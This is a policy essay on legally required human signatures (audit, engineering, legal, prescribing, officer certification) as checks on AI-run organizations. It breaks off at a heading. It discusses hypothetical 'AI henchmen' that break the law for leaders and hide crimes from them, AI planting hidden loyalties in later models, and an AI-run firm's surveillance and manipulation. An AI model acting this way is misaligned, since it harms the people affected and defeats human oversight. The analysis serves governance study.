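# Legally required human sign-off as a check on organizations whose work is done by AI

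## Sign-off roles and the argument that they are a last human check

Some acts have no legal effect until a particular human signs for them. For example, a company whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, and the report must include an outside audit firm's signed opinion on the company's financial statements. If the auditor declines to sign, the company cannot lawfully complete the filing, even if its staff have closed the books and its board has approved the figures.

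*Accountants' reports and attestation reports*, a provision of the SEC's accounting regulations, requires the auditor's report to bear a date and a manual signature, give the city and state where it was issued, identify the financial statements it covers and state the professional standards that governed the audit. The requirement is a legal barrier to filing an unsigned report, not a physical one. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that SEC staff once had to remind companies, through an industry body for auditors, to include a signed audit report in their electronic filings, which suggests that some had been filing unsigned ones. But a company that files an unsigned report has not met its reporting duty, and may then lose access to the quickest route for selling new securities and be delisted by its exchange.

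Not every auditor's signature is accepted. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a company can no longer use an audit firm's reports in new filings once the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects such firms, revokes the firm's registration. This applies even to reports the firm signed while in good standing, and a registered firm would generally have to re-audit the old statements.

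### What makes a position a sign-off role

A sign-off role has four defining features, and the person who holds it is called the signer. First, the role involves a reserved act, which the law allows only a licensed or designated person to perform. Second, the signer personally makes an attestation, a signed statement that something is true or that the work met a required standard. Third, the act has no legal effect without the signature. Fourth, the signer is accountable for the signature and can lose his or her own licence, money or liberty over it.

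Many approvals inside organizations lack one or more of these. An employee who clicks "approve" before an AI agent sends a payment does not hold a sign-off role, because the employer set up the approval step and can remove it, which it cannot do with a court's rule about who signs a pleading.

Five roles in American law come close to the definition.

| Role | Legal basis | What the signer attests | What cannot lawfully proceed unsigned |
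|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Rule 2-02 of the SEC's Regulation S-X | The audit followed the stated professional standards and, in the auditor's opinion, the statements fairly present the company's finances | A public company's annual report |
| Engineer | State licensing statutes, such as California's Professional Engineers Act | The engineer did the work or had responsible charge of it (direct control and personal supervision) | A building permit that depends on engineered plans |
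| Attorney | Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and state equivalents | After reasonable inquiry, the paper has a proper purpose and a basis in law and fact | An organization's pleadings and motions; a federal court must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly corrects it |
| Physician | Federal food and drug law, controlled-substances rules and state practice laws | By implication, the drug serves a legitimate medical purpose for this patient | A pharmacy's dispensing of a prescription drug |
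| Certifying officer | Sections 302 and 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | The officer has reviewed the report and, to the officer's knowledge, it contains no material misstatement and fairly presents the company's finances | A public company's annual and quarterly reports |

Sign-off roles vary in how well they fit the argument that they are a last human check. An audit report carries the firm's signature, as Compliance Week noted, so the person who answers for it is the partner in charge. The firm must name that partner in a separate form, and regulators can bar the partner from the work. Individuals may sign their own court papers, but a corporation cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer, so the attorney's signature matters for organizations in particular. Physicians can give some prescriptions by telephone, and they share the power to prescribe with dentists and, in many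 states, nurse practitioners.

The other four hold licences that someone outside the organization granted and can take away, but the certifying officers are the company's own chief executive and chief financial officer. A chief executive who is behind a harmful plan is very unlikely to refuse to sign for it, so any check would have to come from the chief financial officer. The Sarbanes-Oxley section on *Management assessment of internal controls* also requires a yearly report on the company's controls over its financial reporting, but management issues that report as a body.

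Signers in all five roles face penalties, though these differ in kind. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the statute's requirements risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, and the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years if the officer acted willfully. Courts can sanction attorneys for what they sign. State boards can revoke an engineer's licence, and a physician who knowingly prescribes controlled drugs outside legitimate practice can go to prison. For auditors, the law also restrains people who might pressure the signer. An SEC rule forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to subvert the auditor's duty to audit diligently and report truthfully.

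Each row of the table therefore lists a step that nobody can lawfully complete while the required person refuses to sign. The roles differ a good deal in what the signer must check first.

### Why leaders have needed people who could refuse

Legislatures and courts wrote these requirements to protect investors, patients, litigants and the people who use buildings. The idea that signers might also restrain an organization's leaders starts from the observation that leaders depend on their staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the extreme case. Even dictators need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out directives, and a broad workforce to produce what the state lives on. Any of these people can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it, or tell an outsider about it.

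Part of the check comes from the number of people a plan requires. Building a private army today would take many people over a long period, which Forethought argues makes secrecy virtually impossible. Those people could expose the plan even if none of them dared to refuse outright.

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, shows how much the law relies on individual people to keep organizations lawful. Corporations and governments act only through human agents, in the legal sense of people who act on another's behalf, so the law controls these organizations by putting duties on the humans. An agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions and remains personally liable for an unlawful act even if a superior ordered it. A director who intentionally causes a corporation to break the law breaches a duty to the corporation itself. Soldiers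 must disobey some unlawful orders. Civil servants also have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though the article calls the exact extent of that right unclear. It also quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials."

Employees may refuse to break the law out of conviction as well as fear of punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man", who sees the law purely as a list of consequences and breaks it whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. They contrast him with H.L.A. Hart's "internal point of view", the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to conduct and judges behaviour by it. Real employees are some mixture of the two, so a leader with an unlawful plan has to get past both those who are afraid and those who think it wrong.

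Human staff have not always acted as this check. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that human staff play a large part in keeping states and economies tied to human interests, and they stress that security forces consist of people who can question or refuse orders. They also acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to commit murder and genocide. O'Keefe and colleagues note that middle managers in companies sometimes break the law to meet their superiors' expectations and then hide it from those superiors.

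Refusals by senior people can fail as well. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. But the refusals made the dismissal a public scandal, and a new special prosecutor took over within two weeks.

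### What compliant AI would change

Suppose that AI systems do most of the work. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to their principal, the person they act for, and obey the law only when doing so serves that person. They compare such an agent to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the cargo at risk. But the agent would break the law when that helped its principal. Prosecutors could not offer it a plea bargain in return for testimony. Its memory might be erasable, which would leave less evidence, and it might conceal its crimes even from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

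Fear of punishment and respect for the law can both restrain human officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment, and an agent trained only for loyalty has no independent respect for the law either. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this would appeal to people in charge because AI officials, if successfully controlled, do not build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction.

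Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It expects pressure to make them respect laws, rules and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments. But it worries that leaders have both the incentive and the authority to push for loyalty instead, and that a crisis would weaken scrutiny.

One of its scenarios takes place inside a company and requires no lawbreaking. A leading AI developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity and overrules them. The system will then carry out lawful but unethical orders. Forethought's example is an order to insert hidden loyalties into the next generation of models. Lawful but unethical orders seem to be the more important case for private organizations. Even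 AI that refuses illegal orders, which O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require in high-stakes settings, would still follow many orders that a human engineer might have balked at.

The legal writers worry mainly about governments. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think law enforcement and civil suits can likely provide a significant guardrail on private actors, even if some of them use henchmen. But those remedies mostly come after the harm, while a signer can refuse before the step takes effect. This timing is the main reason to care about signers in companies, where the other remedies are strongest.

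O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also briefly describe what a sign-off role might look like in an organization of this kind. AI investigators apply for a search warrant and collect the evidence, and AI prosecutors prepare the complaint and later pleadings. Human lawyers then approve the written work and formally submit it to the court. The article bases no argument on these lawyers, but they hold exactly the role discussed here, as humans who sign off on work after AI has done it.

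Sign-off roles can be expected to outlast other jobs for a while. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people have influence over institutions largely because institutions need their labour and thinking. That need shrinks as AI becomes better and cheaper, but statutes and regulations will still require a human signature until somebody changes them.

### The argument in seven premises

Put together, these observations give an argument that legally required signers could be among the last people in or near an AI-run organization who can stop its leaders:

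1. Organizations have needed many people who could refuse.
2. AI that complies with whatever leaders ask removes most of those people.
3. The law still reserves some acts to humans.
4. A seriously harmful plan will need at least one such act.
5. The signer will be able to recognize the harm.
6. The signer will be willing to refuse.
7. Nobody will be able to get round the refusal.

The first two premises are meant to show that signers would be the *last* check. If they are false, signers might still be one useful check among several. The other five must all hold for the same plan, or the signature requirement won't stop it, so modest doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gave each of the five an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all five hold at about 33 percent. They are probably not independent. For example, a signer who knows that the organization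 can easily find a replacement has less reason to risk a career by refusing. But a plan that needs signatures from several people gives each of them a chance to stop it.

Any one of the seven can fail even if the other six hold. Staff may have gone along with their leaders so reliably in the past that automating their work removes little check on those leaders. Developers may build AI that refuses some orders, or organizations may keep more human employees than assumed in the argument. A legislature may let machines perform an act that it used to reserve for licensed people.

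Some plans involve no act that the law reserves for a human. *Law-Following AI* describes a scenario set in 2032 in which a president who is losing an election secretly orders the assassination of her opponent. An AI adviser passes the order to a team of AI agents that specializes in cyber operations. Such an order requires no seal, audit opinion or court filing. By contrast, a large accounting fraud at a public company has to get past an auditor every year.

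When a plan does need a signature, the signer vouches for much less than the whole plan. An engineer can verify that a building will stand without learning what its owner plans to do in it, and an auditor can truthfully report that a company correctly accounted for money it spent on something terrible. A signer who does see the harm may sign anyway, out of loyalty, fear of losing the job, or habit. Habit can lead to rubber-stamping, where the signature hardly depends on whether the work is sound.

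A signer's refusal is an effective check only to the extent that it is hard to get around. The organization may turn to substitution, which means getting someone else to sign after the first signer has refused, or it may cheat. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine to save his eyesight, and a warden who wants to punish him for being disrespectful to a guard. The warden forges a note in which the prison physician tells the pharmacist to withhold the doses, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The article uses the story to argue that if an AI system took the warden's place, the prisoner might have nobody left to sue. But the story also shows how a sign-off role can be bypassed, since the physician is never asked and so has no chance to refuse.

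## Which acts need a human signature, and whether the law will keep requiring one

People expect human involvement in many acts where the law does not require it. A chief executive presents earnings to shareholders because investors like to hear from the person in charge, but the figures would be just as valid if a machine read them out. By contrast, the law requires an auditor to sign the accounts behind those figures. Leaders can drop a custom if they accept some bad publicity, so only legal requirements count towards the third premise, that the law still reserves some acts to humans.

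Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, make a similar distinction while estimating how much of each occupation's work AI could do. They used a language model to split about 19,000 job tasks into roughly 99,000 subtasks, then used three models to assess whether people keep an advantage over AI on each one. One possible advantage is "institutional authority", which they call hard where law or regulation makes a human the responsible decision-maker or signatory, as when an accountant certifies financial statements or an engineer stamps structural plans. They call it soft where clients or the public merely expect a human, as with a teacher leading a class discussion. The boundary is rough in places, since their soft cases include an elected official's vote, which nobody else can lawfully cast.

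Their figures suggest that signing takes very little working time. Deciding, approving and exercising professional discretion together make up 6.1 percent of task time, and legally required signatures are presumably only part of that. In a worked example about tax preparers, authorizing a return for submission takes 8 percent of the time spent on the return. Under the ratings, a person still does that step even once AI agents can do most of the rest. But the researchers had told the models that agents cannot replace tasks requiring "professional licensure, legal authority, or fiduciary responsibility", and had asked them to assume current institutions. The ratings therefore reflect the present rules and are not evidence that those rules will last.

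The instructions to the models also listed signing contracts among the things agents cannot do. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' software can form a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms.

### One company's year

Larkmoor Health is a hypothetical Delaware corporation with shares listed in New York. It sells remote medical consultations and delivers drugs from its own warehouses, and AI does nearly all the work. In an ordinary year, Larkmoor would do the following, among many other things.

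| What Larkmoor does | Human signature the law requires |
|---|---|
| Files its annual report | The outside auditor, the chief executive, the chief financial officer and a majority of the directors |
| Files three quarterly reports | The chief executive and the chief financial officer |
| Files its federal income tax return | An authorized officer |
| Builds a warehouse | A licensed engineer, on the structural plans |
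| Sues a supplier in federal court | An attorney |
| Prescribes drugs | A physician or other licensed prescriber |
| Hires staff | Anyone the company designates, on a form about the employee's right to work |
| Fires staff | None in general, though California bars decisions by AI alone |
| Sets prices and buys supplies | None |
| Releases new software | None in general |
| Monitors its staff | None |
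| Lobbies a state legislature | None for the lobbying itself |

Some laws do apply to the acts in the lower rows. Some medical software needs clearance from a federal agency, a few states make employers tell staff about electronic monitoring, and lobbyists generally have to register and disclose what they spend. But none of these rules lets a licensed person hold up the act by refusing to sign.

Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive wants to keep out a union and defeat a state bill that would cap the company's delivery fees. Its AI reads staff messages to find the organizers and gives them fewer shifts. It sends customers misleading notices about the bill through the app, tailors its lobbying to each legislator's weak points, and sells at a loss until the only local competitor closes. Some of these steps are probably illegal, but nobody has to sign for any of them before it takes effect. Some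 much more dangerous plans don't require a signature either. In Forethought's example, an AI developer slips hidden loyalties into its next models, which the law treats as a software release.

Other plans would need a professional's signature. If the chief executive wanted to invent revenue, an auditor would have to sign off on the false accounts. An attorney would have to sign a baseless lawsuit against the union's organizers, and an engineer would have to seal the plans for a warehouse too weak to stand.

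The fourth premise, that a seriously harmful plan will need at least one reserved act, is therefore false as a general claim. It holds fairly reliably for accounting fraud at a public company, dangerous structures, abusive litigation and the misuse of prescription drugs, but mostly fails for surveillance, manipulation and harmful software. The pattern exists because legislatures tend to reserve acts in response to recent disasters. California began licensing civil engineers in 1929, the year after the St. Francis Dam collapsed, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. There is no comparable history of disaster and legislation for most of what an AI-run company could do that earlier companies could not.

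Leaders who expect a refusal can also rearrange a plan so that it needs fewer signatures. Larkmoor could rent an existing warehouse, or cut off the supplier instead of suing. It could leave the stock exchange, and if it had few enough shareholders, it would no longer have to file an audited annual report with the SEC. Its lenders might still require an audit, but they could waive that condition. Each of these moves has drawbacks, particularly leaving the exchange, which would mean losing access to public investors. So a signature requirement can make a plan less attractive even when it doesn't block it.

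### Human directors and how little they must do

Each of Larkmoor's unsigned decisions still falls under at least one human, because corporate law requires human directors. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human rather than a company. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person aged 16 or over.

Some acts do depend on these people. A Delaware corporation, for example, cannot merge with another company without a board resolution. But neither statute sets a minimum amount of work. Delaware allows a board to have others run the business under its direction, and it protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. AI is not on that list, but an officer can present a report that AI wrote. A corporation's charter can also free directors from paying damages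 for careless decisions. A plaintiff who accuses directors of failing to oversee the company must show bad faith, such as never setting up a system for reporting problems or knowingly ignoring warnings from an existing one.

British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and English courts have held that a director who delegates work must still supervise it. This standard is more demanding on paper, but it does not require a director to sign any particular decision at a company like Larkmoor.

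Larkmoor's board could probably fulfil its obligations by meeting four times a year to read AI-written summaries and approve the AI's plan for the next quarter. The directors could vote the plan down, so the rule preserves some human power to refuse. But no outside body licenses them, and a founder who controls most of the votes can usually replace them. A business can avoid the rule altogether by organizing as a Delaware limited liability company, which can have another company as its manager.

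### The case for removing the human

Many of the remaining requirements have critics who think they do more harm than good. In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Orly Lobel (2024) finds it odd that legislators are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest, since that is where human error does the most damage. She proposes a right to demand AI, and sometimes a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. Under her proposal, the law would forbid humans to intervene in some circumstances.

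Lobel would decide whether AI outperforms people by comparing them on six points: how well each does the job, how many people each can serve, how explainable their decisions are, how easy their failures are to detect, how each improves over time, and how liability works. She argues that lawmakers tend to look only at the machine's failures and forget how often people fail at the same job. She attributes this partly to well-known biases, such as a preference for the status quo.

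Her best example comes from aviation. Airliners may fly as little as a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control, so pilots hand over the controls when the margin for error is small. Some of her other evidence is weaker. She cites a federal road-safety agency for the claim that human error is responsible for 94 percent of serious crashes, but the agency warned in its report against treating that figure as a finding of cause or fault.

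All six of Lobel's points concern how well a decision-maker serves an accepted goal, and none covers the case in which the people in charge choose a bad one. An AI system could prescribe more accurately than any doctor and still prescribe whatever its operator told it to. Her argument is strong where honest error is the main danger, but it does not address the loss of people who could refuse such orders.

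If AI prescribing turns out to be safer, requiring a physician's signature will expose patients to avoidable mistakes every day, while the signature will benefit patients as a check on leaders only on the rare occasion when a physician refuses an abusive instruction.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing the removal of a reserved act. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its professional licensing division agree not to enforce certain rules against companies that test AI services, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covered 192 drugs, and the state promised not to enforce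 its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it kept to the contract.

The system checks the earlier prescription and asks the patient about side effects and changes in health. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as routine administrative work that slows clinics down. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the program, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state kept the pilot going but dropped two drugs from the list.

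The first five months of results offer some support to both sides. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They thought 31 percent of the cases the AI passed to a physician did not need one.

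In about 6.5 percent of all cases (the product of the first two figures), physicians held back a renewal that the AI had recommended. Nobody knows how many of those patients would have come to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review.

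The plan was for physicians to review Doctronic's output for the first 250 patients, then review less if the results justified it. As of October 2026, a physician still had to approve every recommended renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

A newer pilot goes further. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering Utah patients AI-written, first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physician review will shrink in stages. Until the app has treated 100 patients, a physician checks every prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews them afterward, once a week. From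 then on, a physician checks at least 10 percent of them once a month.

No person writes the Nolla prescriptions, but each one will carry a clinician's name. For the first 100 patients, the physician holds a sign-off role under the definition. From the 101st patient on, the physician can no longer refuse a prescription before it takes effect and can only inspect it afterward.

This matters little for a tube of acne cream, but it would matter more if a company like Larkmoor joined such a pilot for a wider range of drugs and then adjusted its AI to favour the most profitable ones. The change would reach every patient at once, and the next monthly check might be weeks away. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, raised a related worry in a commentary described by TechTarget: once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it considerably without the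 same scrutiny.

Nolla's pilot is better than Doctronic's in one respect. The company met the licensing board before it received permission, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. A reviewer the company didn't pick may be more willing to report a bad pattern than a physician on its payroll, even if the report comes too late for the first patients. Utah also approved pilots by August AI, for refills, and Expect Fitness, for pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

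### Changes beyond Utah

A state can suspend its own laws but not federal ones, and federal law separately requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if a state statute authorized the system and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will expire unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

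The bill would keep the reserved act but let a machine perform it. Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, has called in *Health Affairs* for a related measure, a licensing framework for AI tools that do clinicians' work. A regulator could withdraw an AI system's licence but could not fine or imprison the system, so somebody else, most likely the developer or the clinic, would have to bear the personal accountability that defines a signer. Mello found that Utah's contract left unclear how far Doctronic would be responsible for errors that injured patients.

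Britain has kept humans accountable while letting AI take over the work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The system drafts letters and court documents, and the client approves each step. It does not propose case law, where language models are prone to invent citations. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces. Philip Young, a co-founder, said at the launch that he was checking all its output but expected to move to checking samples. If the firm does that, its solicitors will be accountable for documents that none of them has read and will have no chance to refuse them.

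Some legislators want to add human involvement instead. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A4731 would give a state agency six months to write a model policy on generative AI, and each of the state's professional licensing boards about nine more to adapt and adopt it. In autumn 2026, a legal commentary on Mondaq reported that the bill had cleared two Assembly committees and was pending in a third, and that neither chamber had passed it.

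A4731's effect would depend on what the boards wrote, especially on when they required a professional to check an AI system's output independently, because A4731 itself does not forbid AI to perform any act or set a penalty for misusing it. It might therefore make existing signatures more meaningful, as California's new SB 574 is meant to do for attorneys, without creating new ones.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone covers a decision that employers could otherwise automate completely. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, SB 7, in October 2025. The ban would give someone at Larkmoor an occasion to object if the AI proposed to fire a union organizer. But that person would be a weak check, because a manager needs no licence to approve a dismissal and depends on the employer for a salary, and the AI can still recommend whom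 to dismiss.

The third premise holds for now, and not all of these changes weaken it. The ones that remove a signature mainly concern routine decisions about individual patients and small debts. None of them affects the signatures of auditors or certifying officers, which matter most when a company's leaders are behind the wrongdoing. But Utah's method could spread to other professions. Under one general law, Utah officials have suspended particular licensing rules by contract, so each further exception requires only an agreement with a company.

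### Whether professions are protecting their incomes

Critics of licensing have long argued that professions defend these rules for the money, and they have some good evidence. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, run by practising dentists, that had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the complaints that led to the orders were about the non-dentists' low prices, and few mentioned harm to patients.

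Supporters of human sign-off requirements often have mixed motives. Lobel describes a California bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Its supporters presented it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical bill in 2024. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, may have similarly mixed motives for doubting that AI can meet the standards that apply to human prescribers.

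A rule can work as a check whatever its defenders' motives. An auditor who supports the audit requirement because it brings in fees can still refuse to sign false accounts. The income may strengthen the check, because people with a valuable licence have more to lose if they sign something untrue. But a signer who depends on one client's fees has a reason not to upset that client.

A profession's attitude to other qualified humans hints at its motives. Letting nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician takes business from physicians but keeps a person who can refuse. If a profession resists that as firmly as it resists AI, income is probably part of the reason, and the American Medical Association has campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners practice independently. Concern about professions protecting their income is therefore a reason to open sign-off roles to more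 kinds of trained people. That would lower the cost of keeping a human signature, but it would also give leaders more people to ask after the first one refuses.

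## What a signer must know or do before signing

A law that requires a human signature does little good if the signer may sign without examining the document. The argument's fifth premise, that the signer will be able to recognize the harm, depends partly on how much the law requires signers to find out first. American law has no common standard. An officer who certifies a company's report can rely largely on what they already know, but an attorney has to make inquiries, an audit partner has to supervise the people who do the audit, and an engineer has to control a design as it develops.

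Lawmakers wrote these standards for organizations in which other people had usually looked at the work before the signer did. The chief financial officer of a conventional company signs after accountants, controllers and lawyers have gone over the figures. At Larkmoor Health, the hypothetical company where AI does nearly all the work, the signer may be the first person to see the figures.

### Officers sign from what they know

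Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a certificate whose wording the SEC prescribes. It begins "I have reviewed this annual report", and the assurances about the report's accuracy each begin "Based on my knowledge". Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate and sets prison terms only for officers who knew that the report did not meet the section's requirements.

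A standard based on knowledge is weak because people who know little can truthfully sign a great deal. Congress partly addressed this by making the same officers responsible for internal controls, the procedures meant to bring important facts to their attention. An officer must therefore have set up such procedures to sign honestly, but can still sign if nothing alarming came up.

A signer who denies knowing about a fraud can be acquitted even when senior colleagues admit to it. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five people who had served as HealthSouth's chief financial officer pleaded guilty over a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

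At Larkmoor, the controls would mostly be software, and few managers would be left to assure the officers in writing about their own departments (sub-certification). The chief financial officer could read the annual report over a weekend, ask the AI about anything odd, and sign. The certificate's wording doesn't require the officer to check the AI's answers against another source, although a court might treat not checking as evidence that the controls were poor.

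### Attorneys must inquire, and in California verify

An attorney must inquire before signing a court paper, and cannot rely only on what they already know. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reproduced in Justia's *Rule 11*), anyone who presents a paper to a court certifies it to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Courts judge the inquiry by what a reasonable person would have done, so an honest signer who inquired too little can still be sanctioned.

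The U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) is an example of too little checking before signing. A publisher accused a competitor of copying its directory, citing as proof ten entries that it said contained planted errors. The trial judge's law clerk spent about an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten contained no error. The Court upheld a sanction against the publisher, which had signed some of the papers itself, and held that good faith was no excuse.

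The version of Rule 11 in that case also treated a signature as a certificate that the signer "has read" the paper. The current rule doesn't mention reading. An attorney who files a paper without reading it has probably failed to make a reasonable inquiry, but no longer falsely certifies having read it.

California has added a stricter duty for citations in court filings. Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), no paper filed in any court may contain citations that an attorney responsible for submitting it "has not personally verified". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes the bill as a response to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on faulty AI output.

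The duty covers every citation, whether it came from AI, a junior colleague or an old brief. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) concludes that attorneys can still delegate research but probably cannot rely solely on someone else's check. If a brief has forty citations and each takes five minutes to verify, the attorney needs more than three hours. A firm that wants to file hundreds of AI-written briefs a week will therefore need many attorneys, which puts more people in a position to refuse to sign.

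The legislature softened the clause shortly before passing it. JD Supra's *California Takes Significant Step Forward to Regulate the Use of AI* quotes an earlier draft that required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* describes the amendment, which removed the reading requirement and changed "the attorney responsible" to "an attorney responsible". An attorney might now argue that it is enough to look a case up in a legal database without reading the opinion. The change to "an" also makes it harder to tell which attorney must check the citations when several sign.

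California keeps the reasonable-inquiry standard for the facts alleged in a filing, even though an invented fact is more likely than an invented citation to ruin a defendant. If Larkmoor sued its union organizers, its attorney would have to verify personally that every cited case existed, but would only have to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the organizers had done what the complaint alleged.

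SB 574 also says that an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI and must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct its errors. Mondaq's commentary notes that the statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". The commentary predicts that highly automated law firms will remain lawful if their attorneys make real decisions at the important points. Federal debt-collection law has a similar idea, "meaningful attorney involvement", which courts have had to define case by case.

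### Audit partners must supervise and review

An auditor's duties begin before signing. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on supervision, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, is responsible for the engagement and its performance. The partner must make sure that team members know the purpose of their tasks and bring significant problems to the partner or another supervisor. Someone must also review their work to judge whether they did and documented it, and whether the results support the conclusions.

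The partner can share these duties with senior team members and doesn't have to repeat their tests. How closely they must supervise the work depends on the company's size and complexity, the risk of misstatement, and the skill of the people doing it. A partner might look only briefly at a junior's count of warehouse stock but spend days on how the company estimated its bad debts.

The standard assumes that team members are people, so an AI system that tests invoices counts as a tool that one of them uses. A junior who finds a strange invoice can worry about it and mention it to the partner. If one associate ran AI agents that tested every transaction at Larkmoor, the partner could probably meet the letter of the standard by supervising that associate and reviewing the file. The partner would then be relying on one person to sense that something was wrong, where an earlier partner might have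 relied on twenty.

### Engineers must control the work as it develops

Of the five professions, only engineering expressly rejects a final review as a sufficient basis for signing. Engineers may seal only work of which they had responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers cites a model law that defines this as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". The engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions or direct the people who do. The society says that reviewing documents others have prepared, without involvement in the design, doesn't qualify.

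A finished drawing shows what the designer chose but not what they rejected or assumed. A column may look more than strong enough on paper because nobody noticed that the soil survey came from the neighbouring plot. Someone who was involved when the team picked the survey has a better chance of catching the mistake than someone who later checks the column against that survey.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes the model law, adopted a position on AI in 2025. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter to licensees from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, reproduces the position, which describes AI as a tool to assist professional judgment, not replace it. Under the position, engineers must independently check AI output before they use it, and the results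 should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data and assumptions behind them. The Idaho board adds that the position is not part of Idaho law or rules.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors went further in guidelines approved in July 2025. An engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, oversee all the data that goes in, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Engineers should use only data they have verified as accurate and complete, and should keep records of inputs and outputs to prove they were in charge. They also shouldn't use AI on a kind of project in which they have no established competence.

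The guidelines interpret a binding state rule that already bars engineers from sealing work they did not have in responsible charge. Under that rule, an engineer must be able to change, reject or approve the work both during its preparation and when it is finished. The engineer therefore has many small opportunities to refuse before the final one. An early objection costs the client little and takes less courage than refusing to seal plans when the builders are waiting.

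### Physicians and what California cut from AB 1979

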